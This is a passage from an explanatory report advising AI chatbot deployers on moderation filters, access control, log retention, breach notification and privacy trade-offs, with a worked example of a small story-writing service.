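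| Plant canaries with vendors | Theft that a vendor has not noticed | Tested | Setup and monitoring |
| Contain an incident | Continued exposure | Inferred, strongly | Downtime |
| Notify users | Users who cannot protect themselves | Advice, and often law | Lost trust, possible lawsuits |
| Publish what happened | Other companies repeating the fault | Advice | Bad publicity |

### Before launch

A policy should state what the service prohibits, what happens after a violation and who may read users' text. Latitude prohibited sexual content involving minors but had not made clear that its staff would read private stories to enforce the rule. People outside the product team should also review the policy, because a filter cannot correct a bad rule, such as Meta's rule on romantic conversations with children. NIST suggests asking affected communities which uses are unacceptable. A deployer can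 also have several people label the same borderline examples independently. If the labelers disagree, the deployer should find out whether the policy's wording is unclear or the labelers hold different values.

Deployers should screen fine-tuning data for both prohibited subjects and personal details. They should then give the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless prompts and compare how often each produces prohibited text. The AI Dungeon case and Abbas and colleagues' experiment with harmful training text both suggest that this is worthwhile, but neither shows how much screening helps. Automatic screening can remove too much harmless text, especially in dialects that filters misjudge, so someone should check a sample of the rejected passages.

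The evidence is stronger for measuring errors on the service's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that thresholds set on public conversations gave different refusal rates on Anthropic's live traffic. A new service has no traffic, but it can pay people to try it and to let staff read their messages. NIST recommends getting participants' informed consent and compensating them for this kind of exercise.

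If the testers write 3,000 permitted messages and the filter flags none of them, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%. The testers may write too few prohibited messages to measure what the filter misses, so the deployer needs a separate set of known violations. The deployer should calculate both error rates for each language, dialect and social group it serves, since Hartmann and colleagues found large differences that an overall average would hide.

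An engineer can test access control by saving a conversation in one account and trying to open it from another through every server function. The test should also cover requests sent straight to the database, because Codeway's app exposed conversations that way. It should run automatically after every change, since AI Dungeon's fault came back after Latitude had fixed it. OWASP advises developers to check a user's permission before a system retrieves stored text. Nobody has run a controlled trial of this practice, but the evidence is about as strong as evidence from cases can be, because the missing check was itself the fault in these cases.

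### In operation

Before turning on a new filter, a deployer can have it score live messages without blocking any. This shows how many users the filter would have interrupted, and nobody has to read a message to count the flags. Latitude would probably have noticed AI Dungeon's false positives this way before players did. Any existing filter should stay on during the trial. A service with no filter yet should run the trial with paid testers, because a filter that blocks nothing leaves ordinary users unprotected. Changes to a chatbot's instructions also need a trial, as Grok's failure in July 2025 showed.

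When a filter flags a reply, the service can generate another one or block it, and reserve bans for violations that a person has confirmed. Latitude and Anthropic both moved towards milder responses after complaints, but no published trial compares these responses with bans. Milder responses are easiest to justify when most flags are false, as they often are when violations are rare. They are not enough for a credible threat against a real person, because a new reply does not protect the target.

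NIST recommends giving users a way to report problems and appeal decisions. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says easy complaints procedures can help services covered by the Online Safety Act. An appeal usually means that someone must read the disputed text, so the user should choose which passage to send. The service should also let users continue without sending anything, unlike AI Dungeon, where one button both continues and sends the text. Successful appeals will reveal some false positives, but many users will rephrase the text or leave instead of appealing.

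Staff should be able to open a conversation only for a stated reason, and someone other than the reader should check the access log. A log may identify a person who leaked a conversation, but it cannot stop people from copying text they are allowed to read, as the Taskup worker did. Limiting how many people can read conversations, and how much they can read, is therefore more useful than closely monitoring many readers. NIST also suggests assessing how explicit or violent text affects the people who have to read it.

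Bekos and colleagues found trackers collecting chat titles on about half of the chatbot sites they tested. The simplest remedy is to load no advertising or analytics scripts on pages that display conversations. A deployer can still measure advertising results on its home page. It can test its site by typing a distinctive phrase into a chat and searching the browser's outgoing traffic for that phrase, both when sending the message and when reopening the chat later.

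In Dragos's experiment, canaries (fake keys placed in requests) revealed thefts that three model hosts had not noticed, which directly supports their use. How well they work for a small deployer depends on what share of the stolen keys a thief tries. If the thief tries one in ten, 50 canaries have a 99% chance of revealing the theft. If the thief tries one in a thousand, the chance is about 5%. As in the experiment, each canary should go into only one request and open nothing of value.

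### Keeping logs or deleting them

Authorities and companies disagree most about how long to keep conversations. Anthropic requires 30-day storage for its strongest models so that it can detect patterns of misuse. NIST recommends analysing the causes of incidents, which is hard without records. A reviewer also can't judge an appeal if the company has deleted the text.

The GDPR's limit on storage and the breaches are both reasons to keep user data for less time. DeepSeek's exposed database held only a few weeks of logs, while Chat & Ask AI's held users' complete histories.

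How long a deployer should store text depends on what it wants to detect. Finding an espionage campaign can require stored text, but a filter can usually recognise a prohibited passage in a story immediately from the scene around it. The case for long storage is therefore much weaker for a story service than for a powerful model that can help with hacking.

Some records don't need to include the conversation. California's SB 243 requires operators to report figures such as the number of crisis referrals each year, and prohibits them from including any personal information about users in those reports. A deployer can store the date, the filter's score and the action taken, then delete the text, but it can't later check whether the decision was right. It must also stop deleting text that it has to preserve for a lawsuit or investigation, as OpenAI did in 2025.

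Age checks create a similar conflict because they can require users to hand over identity documents or selfies. Australia's rules let a companion service avoid these checks if it does not generate explicit content. This protects users' privacy but prevents adults from using the service for lawful explicit fiction.

### After an incident

*Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to confirm the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the damage and assess whether the law requires notification. If a database is open, the deployer should copy the access logs and close the database at almost the same time, since waiting for a full investigation would leave conversations exposed. It should also cancel any keys or login tokens in the exposed files. Codeway reportedly fixed its fault within hours, while WotNot left files open for more than two months after the first warning. NIST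 suggests rehearsing the response to a vendor's failure, which would help a small company learn in advance whom to call.

Under the GDPR as adopted in 2016, a company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches. A deployer that plans for 72 hours will meet either deadline.

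The company can send the authority a partial report and add details later, rather than waiting for complete findings as Latitude did in 2021. It can also tell users before it finishes notifying authorities, although Latitude's lawyers advised notifying authorities first.

In the US, state laws often require notice of a breach only when it exposes listed kinds of data, such as a name with an identity number. A leaked conversation about a marriage might not qualify, even though the person who wrote it would want to know. Curi reports that in October 2026 a federal AI task force announced an industry-wide mandate to give immediate notice of incidents. The task force was responding to Anthropic's use of government systems, so the mandate may have little effect on small deployers.

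A useful notice tells users which conversations were exposed, for how long, and whether the company has evidence of theft or cannot tell. It should also explain what users can do, such as changing any password they typed into a chat. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm notices prevent in cases like these.

Publishing an account of an incident also helps people outside the affected service. NIST suggests recording at least the date, a description, the effects and the people affected. NEAR AI explained in its report how the intruder got in, so other hosts could check for the same weakness. OpenRouter has not named the hosts it removed, which makes it harder for deployers using other routers to avoid them. A company should fix the fault before publishing details that would let others exploit it.

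### Example: a small story-writing service

Suppose a service has 10,000 users and produces 500,000 passages a month with a model it rents. It allows adult fiction but prohibits sexual content involving minors. Users write privately and can publish stories in a shared library. If 0.1% of the passages break the rule, the service must find 500 a month. These figures are assumptions chosen to show how the decisions affect each other.

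The service first runs a small classifier that reads each new passage together with the preceding scene. It catches 90% of prohibited passages and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones. A slower model then checks only the flagged passages against the written policy. It confirms 90% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the wrong ones.

| Filter | Prohibited passages blocked | Permitted passages blocked | Prohibited passages missed |
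|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 450 | 9,990 | 50 |
| Classifier, then policy model | 405 | 500 | 95 |

The service should use both models. The policy model lets through 45 more prohibited passages but prevents 9,490 needless interruptions. In practice the two models may make some of the same mistakes, so the service should test them together.

When both models flag a passage, the service discards it and generates up to two replacements. This adds at most 1,810 passages to the 500,000 generated each month. If the filter blocks the replacements too, the user sees a short explanation and can rewrite the scene, continue from an earlier point or ask for a review. The user keeps their account because the model may have introduced the prohibited content.

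It is harder to decide whether staff should look for persistent abusers. Suppose 40 such users account for 300 of the 405 correct flags, while 50 others who write lawful stories about difficult subjects, such as surviving abuse, receive 250 of the 500 incorrect flags. If flags fall randomly within each group, a rule that staff open any account with at least three flags in a month would expose the accounts of about 39 of the abusers and 44 of the writers.

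| Review of private stories | Private text that staff open each month | Persistent abusers found |
|---|---|---|
| None without the user's request | Only what users submit | None, unless they ask for a review |
| Accounts with three or more flags | About 83 accounts, 44 of them innocent | About 39 of 40 |
| Every flag | 905 passages, 500 of them permitted | Probably all 40 |

Waiting for repeated flags before reading a user's text greatly reduces the amount of reading, but most of the remaining intrusion falls on people who write about painful subjects. A deployer that counted only the accounts opened for review would miss this.

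This service should not open private stories unless the user asks. This means the 40 abusers will stay on the service and receive about 70 prohibited passages a month that the filter misses. The service could reduce this to about 37 by blocking everything the classifier flags in accounts with repeated flags, without the policy model's second check. But that would make the service much harder to use for the 44 innocent writers, so it should not do this unless abuse becomes more common. Another deployer could reasonably choose to review repeated flags. The argument for reading private stories would be stronger if the rule concerned threats to real people, because blocking a passage does not protect them.

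Published stories need stricter moderation because other people can read them. When a published story is flagged or reported, staff can review it without opening anything private, and they can ban authors who repeatedly break the rules. The service should tell authors before they publish that staff may read the story.

Users expect saved stories to remain available, so the service keeps them until the user deletes them, then removes them from backups within 30 days. It keeps blocked passages for 14 days so that users can appeal, which means it holds about 420 at a time. Keeping them for two years would raise that to about 21,700, more than half of them wrongly blocked. The service can keep filter scores without the text for a year to see whether error rates change, but it can't recheck old decisions once the text is deleted.

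The contract with the model provider should require zero data retention, prohibit training on the stories, and bar people from reading or labelling them without the service's permission. It should name every company that receives the text and require notice of a breach within 24 hours, which leaves time to meet the GDPR's deadline. It should also let the service warn users without the provider's approval, because waiting for OpenAI's approval delayed Latitude's announcement in 2021. The service should send a random identifier instead of an email address with each request, and plant canaries (unique marker text) to check for leaks.

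A small customer probably can't negotiate all of these terms, but it can choose the provider whose standard terms come closest. It can also connect to that provider directly, rather than through a router that may forward text to unknown hosts. This may cost more than using the cheapest host for each request. The customer should also have a second provider ready, since Latitude rushed out its 2021 filter partly because it feared losing access to OpenAI's models.

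The shared library would probably bring the service under the UK's Online Safety Act. Recurring characters that befriend users could make the service a companion chatbot under SB 243, so it should publish a self-harm procedure and show helpline details automatically when a user seems to be in danger. If Australia's codes apply, the service has to check ages because it allows explicit fiction. It can use an outside checker that reports only whether the user is an adult, which keeps identity documents out of its own database but adds another vendor that could leak them.
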